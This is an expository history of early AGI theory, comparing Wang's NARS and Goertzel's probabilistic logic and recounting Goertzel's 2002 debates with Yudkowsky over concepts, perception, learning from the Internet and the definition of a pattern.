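The first part covers the As that are Bs, and the second covers the As that are not.

In a collection of 1,000 news articles, 200 are about banks (B) and 500 mention interest rates (C), so s_B = 0.2 and s_C = 0.5. Of the articles about banks, 90 per cent mention interest rates, so s_BC = 0.9. A further 100 articles are about mortgage lenders (A), and 80 per cent of these are also about banks, so s_AB = 0.8. How many of the articles about mortgage lenders mention interest rates?

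Of the 80 that are also about banks, 90 per cent, or 72, should mention interest rates. For the other 20, the rule uses the rate among articles that are not about banks. Of the 500 articles that mention interest rates, 180 are about banks, which leaves 320 among the 800 that are not, a rate of 40 per cent. At that rate, 8 of the 20 should mention interest rates. The total is 80 out of 100, so s_AC = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80.

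The calculation assumes independence, meaning that once we know whether an article is about banks, learning that it is about mortgage lenders doesn't change the chance that it mentions interest rates. This assumption is doubtful for mortgage lenders. Without it, the same figures allow any answer between 60 and 100 articles. The figure of 0.80 looks exact but is the middle of this wide range, and errors from the assumption can build up in a long chain of deductions.

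PTL builds its other kinds of inference from deduction and reversal. Reversal uses Bayes' rule to turn the strength of A → B into the strength of B → A, if the base rates of A and B are available. *Induction* runs from "robins are birds" and "robins fly" to "birds fly". PTL reverses the first premise to find what proportion of birds are robins, then deduces. *Abduction* is risky, as it can run from "bats fly" and "birds fly" to the false conclusion "bats are birds". PTL reverses the second premise to find what proportion of flying things are birds, then deduces. NARS has separate rules for induction and abduction. Each application of these rules yields at most one unit of evidence, so with k = 1 the confidence of the conclusion cannot exceed one half.

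### The rules in use before 2003

NARS already used frequency and confidence in the 1990s, but its deduction rule changed later. The version usually given for the earlier period is

f = f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂), c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

For premises with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.9 and confidences of 0.9 each, the earlier rule gives a frequency of about 0.73 and a confidence of about 0.79. The later rule multiplies the frequencies to get 0.72, and multiplies all four numbers to get a confidence of about 0.58. The later confidence equals the earlier one multiplied by the earlier frequency (0.79 × 0.73 is about 0.58), so the change made the system more cautious, especially when the premises have low frequencies.

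Neither version includes base rates. If 200 of the 1,000 articles mentioned interest rates, the PTL answer would fall from 0.80 to 0.725, and if 900 did, it would rise to 0.90. The NARS answer would stay the same in both cases.

The exact form of PTL before 2003 is less certain. Webmind released an overview of its design but kept the chapter on PTL under a non-disclosure agreement. The deduction rule above comes from Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the later, published form of the logic. In the 2001 overview, Goertzel described the method for computing strengths as frequency-based and proprietary, and said that PTL derived all its inferences from deduction and reversal. PLN also derives its inferences this way, so Webmind's program probably used the same deduction rule or a similar one.

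### Wang's case against probability

Wang objected to probability theory long before he worked with Goertzel. According to Wang's list of publications, his 1986 master's thesis was about a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty, and in 1993 he published a paper on the revision of beliefs in probability theory. He argued that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. A probability of 0.5 may mean that a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, or that nobody has tossed it. One more toss should hardly change the first estimate but should change the second a great deal.

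This is a good argument against using one number, but it is weak against probability in general, because a statistician can describe the coin by a range of possible biases, each with its own probability, that narrows as the tosses accumulate. Under one common choice of starting assumptions, the resulting estimate equals the expectation that NARS computes. Goertzel also gave his links a second number, the weight of evidence. His formula for it, which Trent (2008) quoted in a discussion of PLN, was n/(n + k), with k as a "personality parameter". Wang's formula for confidence has the same form.

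Wang's argument about revision is more fundamental. A system can use Bayes' rule to change a belief when it learns something for which it already has the relevant probabilities, but the rule doesn't cover cases where two sources, each with its own background knowledge, give different probabilities for the same statement. The probabilities alone don't show which source has more evidence. NARS records that information as confidence and uses it to pool the two, as it did with the swans. Goertzel could answer that PTL also stored confidence and could weight its sources in the same way, but he would then be conceding that textbook probability needed this addition.

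Goertzel and Wang agreed that the amount of computation was a further problem. In a section of the 2001 overview that they signed together, they complained that each new piece of information forces a standard Bayesian network to update throughout. They wanted a system that could adjust a few links at a time. PTL did so, but it could no longer fully rely on the main theoretical argument for probability, known as the "Dutch book" argument. This argument holds that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be offered a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. It applies to beliefs that are consistent as a whole, which a program that updates a few links at a time cannot guarantee.

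The deduction rule can give impossible results when its figures are inconsistent. Suppose the program took its base rates from one set of articles and its link strengths from another, and now has s_C = 0.1 with the other figures unchanged. The rule then calculates that −10 per cent of the articles outside banking mention interest rates. A programmer can add a check for such results, but the laws of probability do not determine which of the inconsistent figures to change. Probability theory therefore could not fully justify PTL, although one could still argue that PTL used base rates sensibly.

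Wang thought classical logic and probability should not be treated as universal standards of rationality. According to *NARS as an AGI*, many discussions of rationality treat them this way, and psychologists have judged human reasoning by them. Wang had argued in 1996 that NARS could reproduce several of the supposed errors people make. This counts in favour of NARS as a model of people, who, like NARS, have to reason with too little knowledge. It does not show that the errors are harmless, and a designer who could avoid them would want to.

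### Goertzel's case for probability

Goertzel made his clearest argument on this point in September 2008, well after the original dispute, but it concerns the same difference between the logics. He compared two inferences about a stranger. In the first, Ben and the stranger have both written a book on AGI, so the stranger may be Ben. In the second, Ben and the stranger are both odd, so the stranger may be Ben. The first is far better evidence because few people have written a book on AGI and many people are odd. PLN accounts for this through the base rates, while NARS gives both conclusions the same truth value.

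Wang accepted the calculation. From premises with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, NARS concludes in both cases that the stranger is Ben with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. He replied that NARS had not yet received information on how common the two traits are. If it receives the information that there are about 100 AGI authors and a million odd people, it can form the statements that an AGI author is Ben with a frequency of 0.01 and that an odd person is Ben with a frequency of 0.000001. Deduction from these gives the same low frequencies for the stranger, with a confidence of about 0.81. NARS selects the conclusions with higher confidence, so these replace the earlier ones.

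Wang then used the example against Goertzel. Given only the four original premises, NARS produces a tentative answer, but PLN cannot until someone supplies or assumes the base rates. Wang thought that what PLN calls induction and abduction are special forms of deduction that require more knowledge at the start. A system that must act on too little knowledge needs rules for making a guess and for overriding it later.

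The reply works for this example, but it requires the system to have base rates for most of the traits it compares. Suppose it has a base rate only for oddness, and then detects that the stranger and Ben both have two legs, two eyes, a nose and so on. Each shared trait adds a little favourable evidence, however common the trait is. Six are enough to raise the confidence that the stranger is Ben to about 0.83, above the 0.81 of the deduction that counts against it. To prevent this, NARS would have to learn how common each trait is or ignore the uninformative ones. People seem to do this without effort, and probability theory explains why they should. Goertzel was right that a trait's rarity matters, although, as Wang rightly pointed out, a system often has to answer before it knows which traits are rare.

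### One logic or several methods

Goertzel also doubted that any logic could be the whole of a mind. At Webmind he called reasoning "one part of the mind" and relied on other processes to direct it. The rules of inference determine what follows from two links, but the program also needed a way to choose which of several billion links to try. It used spreading activation for this, and would look for logical relations between a node and the nodes that received most of its activation. Nodes that were important at the same time were also candidates.

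For harder problems, Goertzel relied on an evolutionary process to generate new concepts, which the reasoning module then evaluated. Such a process creates many candidates, keeps the best and recombines their parts, so it can produce concepts that barely resemble anything the system already has. He saw no other way for the system to learn a language or a complex skill.

Goertzel applied this argument to NARS in an exchange with James Rogers, some time after February 2003. Each rule in NARS joins a couple of terms into a new one, so the system can build a large concept only piece by piece. Goertzel thought this would often fail and that a mind also needs ways to make a large compound concept in one step. Rogers answered that NARS would scale well with proper engineering, and that a system with several ways of representing knowledge would not. Goertzel replied that Novamente had only one representation,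 on which several processes worked. Those processes all used probabilities, so each could use the others' results, which gave him a practical reason for choosing probability apart from its merits as a logic.

Building a combination piece by piece fails when no part of it is useful without the rest. If a disease appears only in patients who have three genes together, and no single gene or pair makes a difference, a system that keeps only promising pairs will never find the combination of three. But evolutionary search has trouble with this problem too, because it also needs partial successes to select from. Goertzel's argument is stronger for problems in which a large combination can be partly right even though its small parts look useless. He gave no example of such a problem that Novamente had solved and NARS could not.

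Wang could reply that several methods need something to coordinate them, and that the coordinator would face the same shortage of knowledge and time. NARS gives each concept and task a priority and divides its computing time accordingly, so reasoning and the control of reasoning belong to one design. Webmind's experience gives this view some support, since the hundreds of settings that governed its cooperating processes were among the main reasons the team could not tune it. In an undated message to the AGI list, Wang called the treatment of uncertainty a very small but necessary part of an AGI's design.

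### When they parted

Their own documents narrow the date to the three years they spent at the company. Wang had already outlined his whole logic when he arrived in April 1998. Goertzel wrote in March 2001 that the team had created the reasoning module under the strong influence of NARS, and that it "now has two versions". PTL therefore probably came second, as a revision of Wang's approach by colleagues who had worked with it. Goertzel described it as somewhat similar to NARS but based on probability theory. In the same manuscript he called Wang's approach a "peculiar Peirce-inspired version of probabilistic logic", referring to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, though Wang is unlikely to have accepted the word "probabilistic".

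In 2001 Goertzel presented the two logics as variants being tested and did not say which had done better. The company closed the next month. That June, Wang published a comparison of his confidence measure with probability-based approaches. Goertzel carried the probabilistic logic over to Novamente.

The reasons for the split are harder to date. The 2001 overview records the technical difference, that PTL needs only deduction and reversal, but gives no argument for preferring it. The arguments about rare traits and large compound concepts both come from 2003 or later, and perhaps neither man put them that way at Webmind. Goertzel's description of "long-running debates" between them is also a later recollection. In the same message, he said he argued with Wang's ideas because he considered them worth arguing with, unlike most ideas in the field. He predicted that Wang, if he ever completed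 NARS, would add other methods and replace his formulas for induction and abduction. In 2008 Wang was still defending separate rules for both.

### NARS and PLN since

Wang and Goertzel continued to collaborate despite the disagreement. They edited several books together, and Wang thanked Goertzel for comments on a 2012 draft of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*. The 2013 AGI conference included a workshop on their old question, titled "Probability Theory or Not?", where Wang argued that probability could not provide a foundation for AGI.

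PLN became part of OpenCog. NARS has an open-source version too, and Wang published a second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic* in 2025 and a book in Chinese on the logic of adaptation in 2026. Others have used NARS in a project with the network company Cisco to detect unusual events in cities and in one with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on collision warnings for drivers. Both projects combined NARS with other techniques, including neural networks. These mixed systems don't refute Wang's claim, which was about what a mind needs, but engineers have so far found his logic most useful as one component among several.

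Goertzel returned to the comparison in *PLN and NARS* (2024), where he presented both logics as remedies for the reasoning errors of large language models. Those models have since become much better at mathematics, which weakens that motive. He also multiplied strength by confidence in each logic and found that the two often give similar answers when the base rates are very uncertain. Wang designed NARS for those conditions, and under them the choice between the logics matters much less than either man had supposed. It matters more when a system has good base rates, because PLN uses them in every inference and NARS has to learn them as separate statements.

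## Goertzel's objections to Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence

Wang and Goertzel disagreed about how to calculate uncertainty, but both thought a program could reason with statements about how one term relates to another. Yudkowsky thought such statements left out most of a mind. Semantic networks store knowledge as named nodes joined by links, and in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called them "poisonous to AI research". He argued that if a programmer gave every node a random new name, nothing would show whether node G0025 had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". He wrote this in a chapter for Goertzel's planned book, while Goertzel was building Novamente out of nodes and links.

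Yudkowsky sent the draft to SL4 on 7 April 2002, two weeks before he announced it on the Extropians list. Goertzel reviewed it there on SL4. Yudkowsky replied on 13 April, Goertzel answered the same night, and Yudkowsky sent his next long reply on 4 May. They argued about perception, the origin of concepts, whether thoughts come one at a time, and whether an infant AI could learn from the Internet.

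### The five levels

Yudkowsky's theory, which he named *deliberative general intelligence* (DGI), describes a mind as having five levels, each made from the one below. He used arithmetic to illustrate his old complaint that AI researchers imitated thoughts and ignored the layers underneath. A research team that did not know how computers add, and stored every sum as a separate fact, would need a table of 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion, to add two 32-bit numbers. An adding circuit replaces that table with a few rules about single bits. Similarly, a mind that can picture a journey doesn't need a stored rule that anyone who goes from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy did not prove this mistake had caused AI's troubles.

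Yudkowsky illustrates how the levels fit together with an AI in a simulated world of billiard balls. The AI has to work out for itself that the red balls open a lock.

The lowest level is *code*, which here includes the program that stores each ball's position, speed and colour as numbers. The corresponding level in a person is neurons.

The second level consists of *sensory modalities*, which the programmers also write. Like the codic cortex, a modality for billiards works up from simple features to complex ones, until the AI perceives coloured objects in groups. It must also recognise a thing as the same when its appearance changes, as people do with a tilted chess pawn. Yudkowsky also wanted each feature detector to work in reverse, so that the AI could imagine a ball as well as perceive one.

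The AI learns its *concepts*. After some successes and failures, a background process detects that the balls that opened the lock have similar colours. A more careful check confirms this, and the AI stores the central colour and the usual spread around it as the core of a new concept, red. It can then test whether another ball is red, or turn an imagined ball red. The second task is harder because a person who imagines a red lemon keeps the lemon's shape, shading and texture, whereas a program that painted every point the same red would produce a flat patch.

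A *thought*, such as "that ball is red", is a temporary structure of concepts that changes what the AI is imagining or attending to. *Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts directed at a goal. For example, to open a lock, the AI asks itself which ball to try, notices a red one, predicts that it will work and moves towards it. If the lock stays shut, the AI treats the failure as a new question and rechecks its belief about red balls.

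Yudkowsky summarised the middle of the scheme as follows: "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." He acknowledged that red is an easy case because the modality provides nearly everything the concept requires. For harder concepts, he needed a way of storing them that would let the AI recognise examples, imagine new ones, combine concepts and learn them from experience with a reasonable amount of computation. He called meeting all these requirements at once the fundamental challenge, and the paper does not offer a solution.

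### Perception and imagery

Goertzel used "perception" to mean processing stimuli from the outside world. Yudkowsky seemed to apply the word to almost everything in the mind, so Goertzel could no longer tell perception from cognition. The confusion was understandable, since Yudkowsky had labelled the second level "sensory modalities" and given sight, sound, touch, taste and smell as the main examples.

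Yudkowsky replied that, besides sensory perception, people have *abstract imagery*, in which they keep track of objects and properties that belong to no single sense. He cited an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When the rats then received two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four. He inferred that rats have a sense of quantity that sight and hearing share, and suggested that mathematicians imagine abstract objects in a similar way.

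The experiment supports the inference about rats but provides little evidence about mathematicians. Goertzel thought people sometimes go from one abstraction to another without anything he would call imagery. He found visual thinking useful for calculus but much less useful for abstract algebra, where the structures have symmetries unlike those of ordinary space.

By May, Yudkowsky had concluded that he and Goertzel came from different research traditions. Computer scientists usually treat perception and cognition as separate systems, while brain scientists use "perception" more broadly. He recommended books and papers by the psychologists Lawrence Barsalou and Stephen Kosslyn, and finally defined "imagery" as working memory in the senses and in a few other faculties, such as the sense of number, the ability to keep track of objects, and the perception of one's own thinking. This definition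 largely answers Goertzel's complaint about the word, because it excludes things such as stored concepts.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed about design. As Yudkowsky understood Novamente, thinking about a cat meant activating a symbol for "cat" and the statements that contained it. He wanted an AI to construct something more like a model of the cat, from which it could read off facts that nobody had stored. He pointed out that when people imagine a cat, a cat-shaped pattern of activity appears in the visual cortex. This evidence concerns how people picture cats and does not bear on Goertzel's algebra.

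Yudkowsky had allowed for some of what Goertzel described. In one of the paper's examples, an AI believes that all penguins are green and hears of a red object that costs $1,000. It can conclude that the object is not a penguin by comparing the concepts, without picturing anything. Yudkowsky argued that the AI knows red excludes green only because it has seen colours. He made imagery the foundation of all reasoning, while Goertzel treated it as one method among several. Experiments with rats or cats could not show which approach would make the better program.

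### Where a new concept comes from

Goertzel also objected to the division between learned concepts and invented thoughts. The mathematicians Moore and Penrose invented the pseudoinverse of a matrix, he wrote, and he learned it from a textbook. He then made up a concept on the spot: the functions on the interval from −5 to 5 whose third derivative stays between 0 and 1. In symbols, the condition is

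0 ≤ f‴(x) ≤ 1 for −5 ≤ x ≤ 5

The function x³/12 qualifies because its third derivative is always 1/2, but x³, whose third derivative is 6, does not. Goertzel asked in what sense he had learned this concept, when he had just invented it.

Yudkowsky answered that he had done both. He said that deliberation had produced imagery of such functions, and a separate process had then generalised from it and stored the result. He added that the result wasn't much of a concept until it had a name, and proposed "dodomorphic fizzbin". Goertzel replied that he had nameless concepts all the time and named them only to write them down or tell somebody about them.

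The disagreement over whether concepts need names was mostly about terminology. In Novamente, any structure of nodes and links could become a node itself, so the program could refer to it without naming it. In DGI, a concept defined by such a structure was a passing thought until the mind stored it in a reusable form, and Yudkowsky could not see how a later thought would retrieve it without a name. Requiring a name was too strict. He had suggested in the paper that evolution developed the machinery for concepts long before language, so a concept evidently needs some means of retrieval, but not necessarily a word.

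The disagreement about where concepts come from was more serious. Goertzel believed that people make many new concepts by combining old ones and parts of old ones, and he wanted his programs to do the same. Yudkowsky accepted that many new concepts come from two older ones, but he thought that people combine them in mental imagery, not by mixing their stored representations. In the paper, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He himself pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. In his attempted reconstruction, his mind turned the flat triangle into a pyramid because a bulb is solid, then rounded the edges because sharp glass would be dangerous. A program that only joined the definitions of "triangular" and "light bulb" would not have detected either problem.

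Goertzel's functions fit both accounts. No picture is needed to see that the average of two such functions is another one, because the average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also in that range. The same bounds also imply that the second derivative never falls and rises by at most 10 across the interval. Many people would find this easier to see by imagining a graph whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

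Goertzel relied partly on introspection: it felt to him as if he combined concepts in this way. Yudkowsky asked how he could tell from the inside that his brain had mixed the underlying representations. Goertzel's introspection therefore carries little weight on this point. Goertzel also cited the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, whose theory of "neural Darwinism" describes selection among groups of neurons. Yudkowsky admitted he had not read Edelman's books. He could see how short-lived patterns of activity might copy themselves and compete, but he knew of no mechanism by which the brain could copy a long-term structure, which Goertzel's version seemed to need.

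Goertzel and Yudkowsky were closer on what an AI should do. Yudkowsky granted that mixing the internals of concepts might be worth adding to an AI that already had all five levels. He had gone further in his paper, where an AI builds the concept "five" from a procedure that matches the objects in a new group one by one with those in a remembered group of five, and checks that none are left over on either side. If the AI changes the procedure to require at least one object left over in the new group, it has the concept "more than five". Yudkowsky wanted concepts to have parts so that an AI could alter them in this way. This is very close to what Goertzel called opening concepts up and playing with their internals, although Yudkowsky would have had the AI do it by thinking about the procedure.

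Goertzel agreed that his own method could not work alone, but he thought the same of Yudkowsky's theory, Deliberative General Intelligence (DGI). He said that DGI without his method was "fine for dogs and bunnies", but that human creativity needed both. Yudkowsky replied that the concepts in Novamente, Goertzel's system, had no internal structure to examine.

### Whether thoughts come one at a time

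In the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the mind "speaks" one thought at a time. Goertzel believed that several streams of conscious activity could run at once, and he asked for a definition of "thought" that did not already limit the mind to one at a time.

Yudkowsky replied with an example about a person who has to finish a paper and wants ice cream. The person thinks about finishing the paper, then about wanting ice cream, then about the spelling in section 3, then about the day's calories, and so on. Both lines of deliberation are in progress, but their sentences alternate. Goertzel answered that the first three thoughts would seem simultaneous to him, and that he would want "REALLY HARD neurological proof" before he believed otherwise.

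Yudkowsky compared reading this to running into a brick wall. He wondered, half seriously, whether their theories had shaped their minds into different architectures. Then he decided that Goertzel was counting everything active in the background. He agreed that a person can want ice cream and notice a spelling mistake at the same moment, but said that nobody can pronounce two inner sentences at once.

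The narrower claim is much more plausible, but it covers only inner speech. In the paper, Yudkowsky had defined thoughts more broadly, as including all major events in mental imagery, whether or not they are put into words, and he gave no evidence that these occur one at a time. The disagreement mattered little for AI design, since he had called one thought at a time "just the human way of doing things" and expected that an advanced AI might run several at once.

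### Houston's comments on brains and hardware

Another reader, Ben Houston, had already placed the limit where Yudkowsky later did. Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience at Carleton University in Ottawa, sent comments on 8 April. He thought cognition was parallel at every level except for a few bottlenecks, the obvious one being speech.

Houston also thought Yudkowsky was too worried about parallel computing. Programmers find it hard to divide an arbitrary problem among many processors, but a fixed algorithm often allows shortcuts. Houston knew of special-purpose machines for drug research that performed trillions of operations a second and cost less than a million dollars. This correction was less useful to Yudkowsky, who expected to keep changing his algorithms, than to someone with a finished design.

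Some of Houston's corrections were to numbers. Yudkowsky had written that neurons can send at most about 200 signals a second, and concluded that anything the brain does within a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps. Houston called 200 a typical figure and said that some neurons reach 1,000. This hardly affects the argument, because a two-gigahertz processor is ten million times faster than a neuron sending 200 signals a second and two million times faster than one sending 1,000. The brain has to make up for its slowness with parallelism in either case.

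Yudkowsky had also estimated that a signal could get from any neuron to any other within about one "tick" of the brain's clock, or a two-hundredth of a second. At 150 metres a second, a signal travels 75 centimetres in that time, more than enough to cross the brain. Houston objected that signals pass through several neurons on the way, and put the delay at five ticks or more. His figure is more useful to a designer who wants to know how quickly distant parts of a brain can cooperate, because it describes the routes that brains mostly use, while Yudkowsky's assumes a direct fibre.

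Houston's comment on vision bore more directly on the theory. DGI needs feature detectors that run in reverse, and Yudkowsky had written that the large bundles of fibres leading back from the visual cortex towards the eyes had no standard explanation and fitted his theory. Houston replied that many papers suggested these fibres help to control contrast. The fibres might do both jobs, but if they have another use, their existence is weak support for DGI. Houston also asked why Yudkowsky had not used the psychologists' concept of working memory, which matched his account of thought. In May, Yudkowsky defined imagery in terms of working memory.

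### The Internet and the Chinese dictionary

Yudkowsky wanted to raise an infant AI in small artificial worlds, with tasks that grew harder in steps. He suggested billiards, a large Go board and a simple programming language. Goertzel saw no reason the AI could not learn from the Internet.

Yudkowsky based his objection on the idea of a *fitness landscape*, which shows how good each possible solution is and which solutions lie close together. A learner can improve by small changes in a smooth landscape, but almost every small change makes things worse in a rugged one. Goertzel complained that the landscapes Yudkowsky called smooth have bumps at every scale, and that mathematicians would call them fractal. Yudkowsky thought the Web offered no gradual route from simple concepts to complex ones, because people had written it for other people. An AI could easily learn the regularities in links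 and directories, but they were too simple to teach it much. The meaning of the pages would be useful, but the AI would have no way to learn it. He borrowed a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had likened this kind of problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

Goertzel answered that "The Net is not just Web pages". He suggested that an AI could trade on the financial markets, or discuss biological databases with biologists in a formal language. It would start with such data and then move on to related text, such as financial news and descriptions of genes. Yudkowsky saw markets and gene databases as separate environments that happened to be on the same network. He thought each would need its own specialised machinery, and did not believe that one general learning process could handle them all.

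### What systems trained on text have shown

Large language models have since learned by the kind of gradual route that Yudkowsky thought the Web lacked. During training, such a model reads a passage and assigns a probability p to the word that comes next. Its error is −log₂ p, measured in bits. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 1 per cent, the error is about 6.6 bits, and if a small adjustment raises the probability to 2 per cent, the error falls to about 5.6. Slight improvements therefore reduce the error long before the model predicts well. The model can reduce it by learning which words are common, then which words go together, then grammar, and then what the passage is about.

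GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from text alone and could translate, answer factual questions and pick up a new task from a few examples. The systems of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable and can write working software, but they are a less clean test of learning from text alone because many also learn from images, human ratings and practice on problems with checkable answers.

The dictionary turned out to be a poor comparison because it contains only definitions. The Web also contains recipes, arguments, instructions and stories, and the way words occur together in them reflects how things go together in the world. For example, "hamburger" appears near "eat" and "bun", and "chair" near "sit". A language model starts with only arbitrary numbers for words, equivalent to names like G0025, and still learns to use "hamburger" and "chair" correctly. Later work also counts against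 Yudkowsky's doubt about general learning. Engineers now use much the same kind of neural network for text, images, sound and computer code, and the network learns most of the features that he expected programmers to design.

His forecast was more reasonable in 2002, after Webmind's failure with text and long before anyone could train a model on trillions of words. Such models don't show that he was wrong about people, since children learn to speak from far less language while they look at and handle things. Philosophers still dispute Harnad's question of whether a model that uses words correctly also understands them. Yudkowsky regarded prediction as a weaker test of intelligence than choosing or inventing actions, and developers have needed further kinds of training to make language models act reliably.

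Goertzel was right that an AI could learn from the Internet, but wrong that it had to start with numerical and biological data and move on to language later. The systems that succeeded started with text.

### What Yudkowsky agreed to change

Yudkowsky conceded only points of wording. He considered adding a paragraph to explain that sensory perception is a special case of perception, and by May he accepted that readers from computer science would need some such warning. He put "smooth" on a list of terms to clarify, but he had already spent more time on the paper than planned and did not promise to make the changes. He also considered renaming "sensory binding", his term for a correspondence between a mental model and the world that need not involve the senses. Yudkowsky seems to have revised the paper after Houston read it, because the footnote numbers have shifted, but he kept both "smooth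 fitness landscapes" and "sensory binding". In November 2002 he was still directing readers to the online preprint, by then at an address that used the name LOGI.

Goertzel thought he was confused because Yudkowsky used ordinary terms in slightly unusual senses and because each man generalised from his own introspection. He could not judge how deep the second problem went until they had dealt with the terminology. He recalled that a shared vocabulary had removed about 75 per cent of his differences with Wang, and that they had put the rest down to intuition.

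Yudkowsky guessed that vocabulary would account for at most 25 per cent of their disagreement, and perhaps only 15. He found Novamente hard to imagine because, in his opinion, "you're doing everything wrong". The exchange supports his guess on perception and the origin of concepts, where the two still wanted to build different programs after they had sorted out the words. On 14 April, Yudkowsky (2002) had already continued part of the discussion under a new subject line, *Patterns and intelligence*, where they argued about Goertzel's central idea, the pattern.

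## The dispute over what a pattern is

Goertzel had based his theory of mind on patterns since before Webmind existed, and he expected Novamente to think by finding them. On 14 April 2002, Yudkowsky traced a disagreement about evolution and neural networks to the different meanings he and Goertzel gave the word "pattern". As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel looked at how simple a pattern is, while Yudkowsky looked at how much computing it saves.

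### Goertzel's definition

Goertzel called a pattern "a representation as something simpler". A process is a pattern in X if it produces X, at least approximately, and is simpler than X. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, had put this into a formula. A program y that works on data z to produce x is a pattern in x if

a|y| + b|z| + r·T(y, z) < |x|

In the simplest case, |y|, |z| and |x| are the lengths of the program, the data and the thing itself, and T is the number of steps the program takes. The weights a, b and r set how much the program's length, the data's length and the number of steps count.

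Goertzel's own example was the 25-digit string 1000110001100011000110001, which is 10001 five times over. A simple machine can produce it by starting with 11111 and replacing each 1 with 10001. Goertzel counted 11 symbols for the instruction, 5 for the data and 5 steps for the replacements. With every weight at 1, the total is 21, which is less than the string's length of 25, so this is a pattern. If the steps have weight 0, the total falls to 16. If they have weight 2, it rises to 26 and this is no longer a pattern.

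Goertzel also graded patterns by *intensity*, the proportion of the original complexity that they save. Here the intensity is 4/25, or 16 per cent, if time is counted and 36 per cent if it is not. For an approximate pattern, he multiplied the pattern's complexity by one plus the distance between the output and x. In *The Evolving Mind*, Goertzel (1993) gave the example of a picture of a flower that a computer stores as a very small file. The unpacked picture may differ slightly from the original, but the file and the unpacking process are still a simple way to capture most of it.

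In his summary for SL4 readers, Yudkowsky wrote c(X) for the complexity of X, meaning the size of the smallest program that produces X. (Strictly, he meant the smallest Turing machine, an idealised simple computer.) A trillion repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because any program that prints it must contain nearly the whole string.

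Goertzel used this measure but thought it measured disorder, because it gives random digits a higher score than a human being. He preferred to measure how much pattern a thing contains. The set of all patterns in X is its *structure*, St(X). A random string contains almost no patterns. The *relative complexity* c(X|K) is the length of the extra program a system needs to produce X if it already has K. For example, a system that can list the prime numbers needs only a few more instructions to list their squares.

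These terms also complete Goertzel's definition of intelligence. *intelligence* (Goertzel, 2002) defines it as "the ability to achieve a variety of complex goals in complex environments". If complexity is the amount of pattern, a system is more intelligent when it can achieve goals that contain more pattern in environments that contain more pattern. He thought the definition was rigorous once someone chose a formal measure of complexity, but admitted that it would be hard to turn into an IQ test. Wang had included limited resources in his definition. Goertzel's doesn't mention them, although a goal with a deadline implies limited time.

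Goertzel's essay *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002), written the month before the exchange, even defined a mind as the set of patterns in a system plus those that emerge between the system and its environment. Yudkowsky concluded that Novamente's purpose was to increase the amount of pattern it contained. This leaves out Goertzel's qualification that not all patterns are equally "mind-ish", and that one would have to measure how closely each is connected with the system's intelligent behaviour. Without that qualification, a disk full of repetitive strings would count as a substantial mind.

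### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky counted Y as a pattern in X only if Y approximates X well enough to be useful and takes less computing than X. He reached this definition while thinking about how a seed AI would improve itself, and he illustrated it with a decision such an AI would face.

Suppose an AI has a concept that is occasionally relevant to what it is thinking about. Someone, perhaps the AI itself, writes a small piece of code that brings the concept up when certain conditions hold. This code may run constantly and seldom find anything. If each check uses 1 unit of computing, 1,000 checks use 1,000 units. If the conditions hold twice in those checks, and the AI would otherwise use 300 units searching for the concept each time they hold, the code saves only 600 units. The AI is then better off without the code, however short and elegant it is. If each search would take 3,000 units,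 the code saves 6,000 and is worth keeping.

Yudkowsky also replaced Goertzel's "similar" with "useful", because he could not think of a good general measure of similarity. His example was programs that list the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Two such programs may look nothing alike and still do the same job, while replacing a single instruction with a zero can make a program worthless but leave its text almost unchanged. A measure that compares the text of programs gets both cases wrong.

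This is a good objection to comparing texts, but Goertzel's formula allows any measure of distance, including one that compares what two programs do. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his term "useful" has a drawback too. An approximation is useful only for some purpose, so his definition makes sense only inside an AI that is already trying to predict or change something.

### An illustration: the 40th Fibonacci number

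This example, which is not from the exchange, shows the difference between simplicity and the amount of computation required. With F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, the 40th Fibonacci number, F(40), is 102,334,155. Two short programs can compute it.

One program computes F(n) directly from the definition. It calls itself to find F(n − 1) and F(n − 2), then adds the results. It doesn't store earlier answers, so it computes the same numbers repeatedly. Finding F(n) takes one call plus all the calls for the two smaller numbers, for a total of 2F(n + 1) − 1. For n = 40, that is 331,160,281 calls.

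The other program keeps the last two numbers and repeatedly replaces them with the next pair. It needs about 40 additions.

| | Plain recursion | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two lines | One or two lines |
| Work to find F(40) | About 331 million calls | About 40 additions |

Their program lengths are nearly the same, but the amount of computation they need differs by a factor of millions. A system that had to choose between them would get almost no help from c(X).

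Goertzel's full formula does distinguish the loop from the recursive program. The first 40 Fibonacci numbers have 178 digits in total, and either program can print them with fewer than 80 characters of code. If running time is ignored, both programs are patterns in the list. If each call or addition counts as much as one character, the loop still qualifies, with a total below 120, but the recursive program's total is hundreds of millions too high. The example is therefore an argument against a definition that ignores time. The next day's message was about whether Goertzel's definition ignored time.

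### "Generic" and "general"

The exchange had started with the question of whether evolution is intelligent. Goertzel thought that any method able to search for good solutions without knowing how a problem works has "a kind of 'general intelligence.'" He included evolution, some neural networks and some search methods, but thought they simply use too many resources. Human brains, in his view, achieve far more general intelligence for the same space and time.

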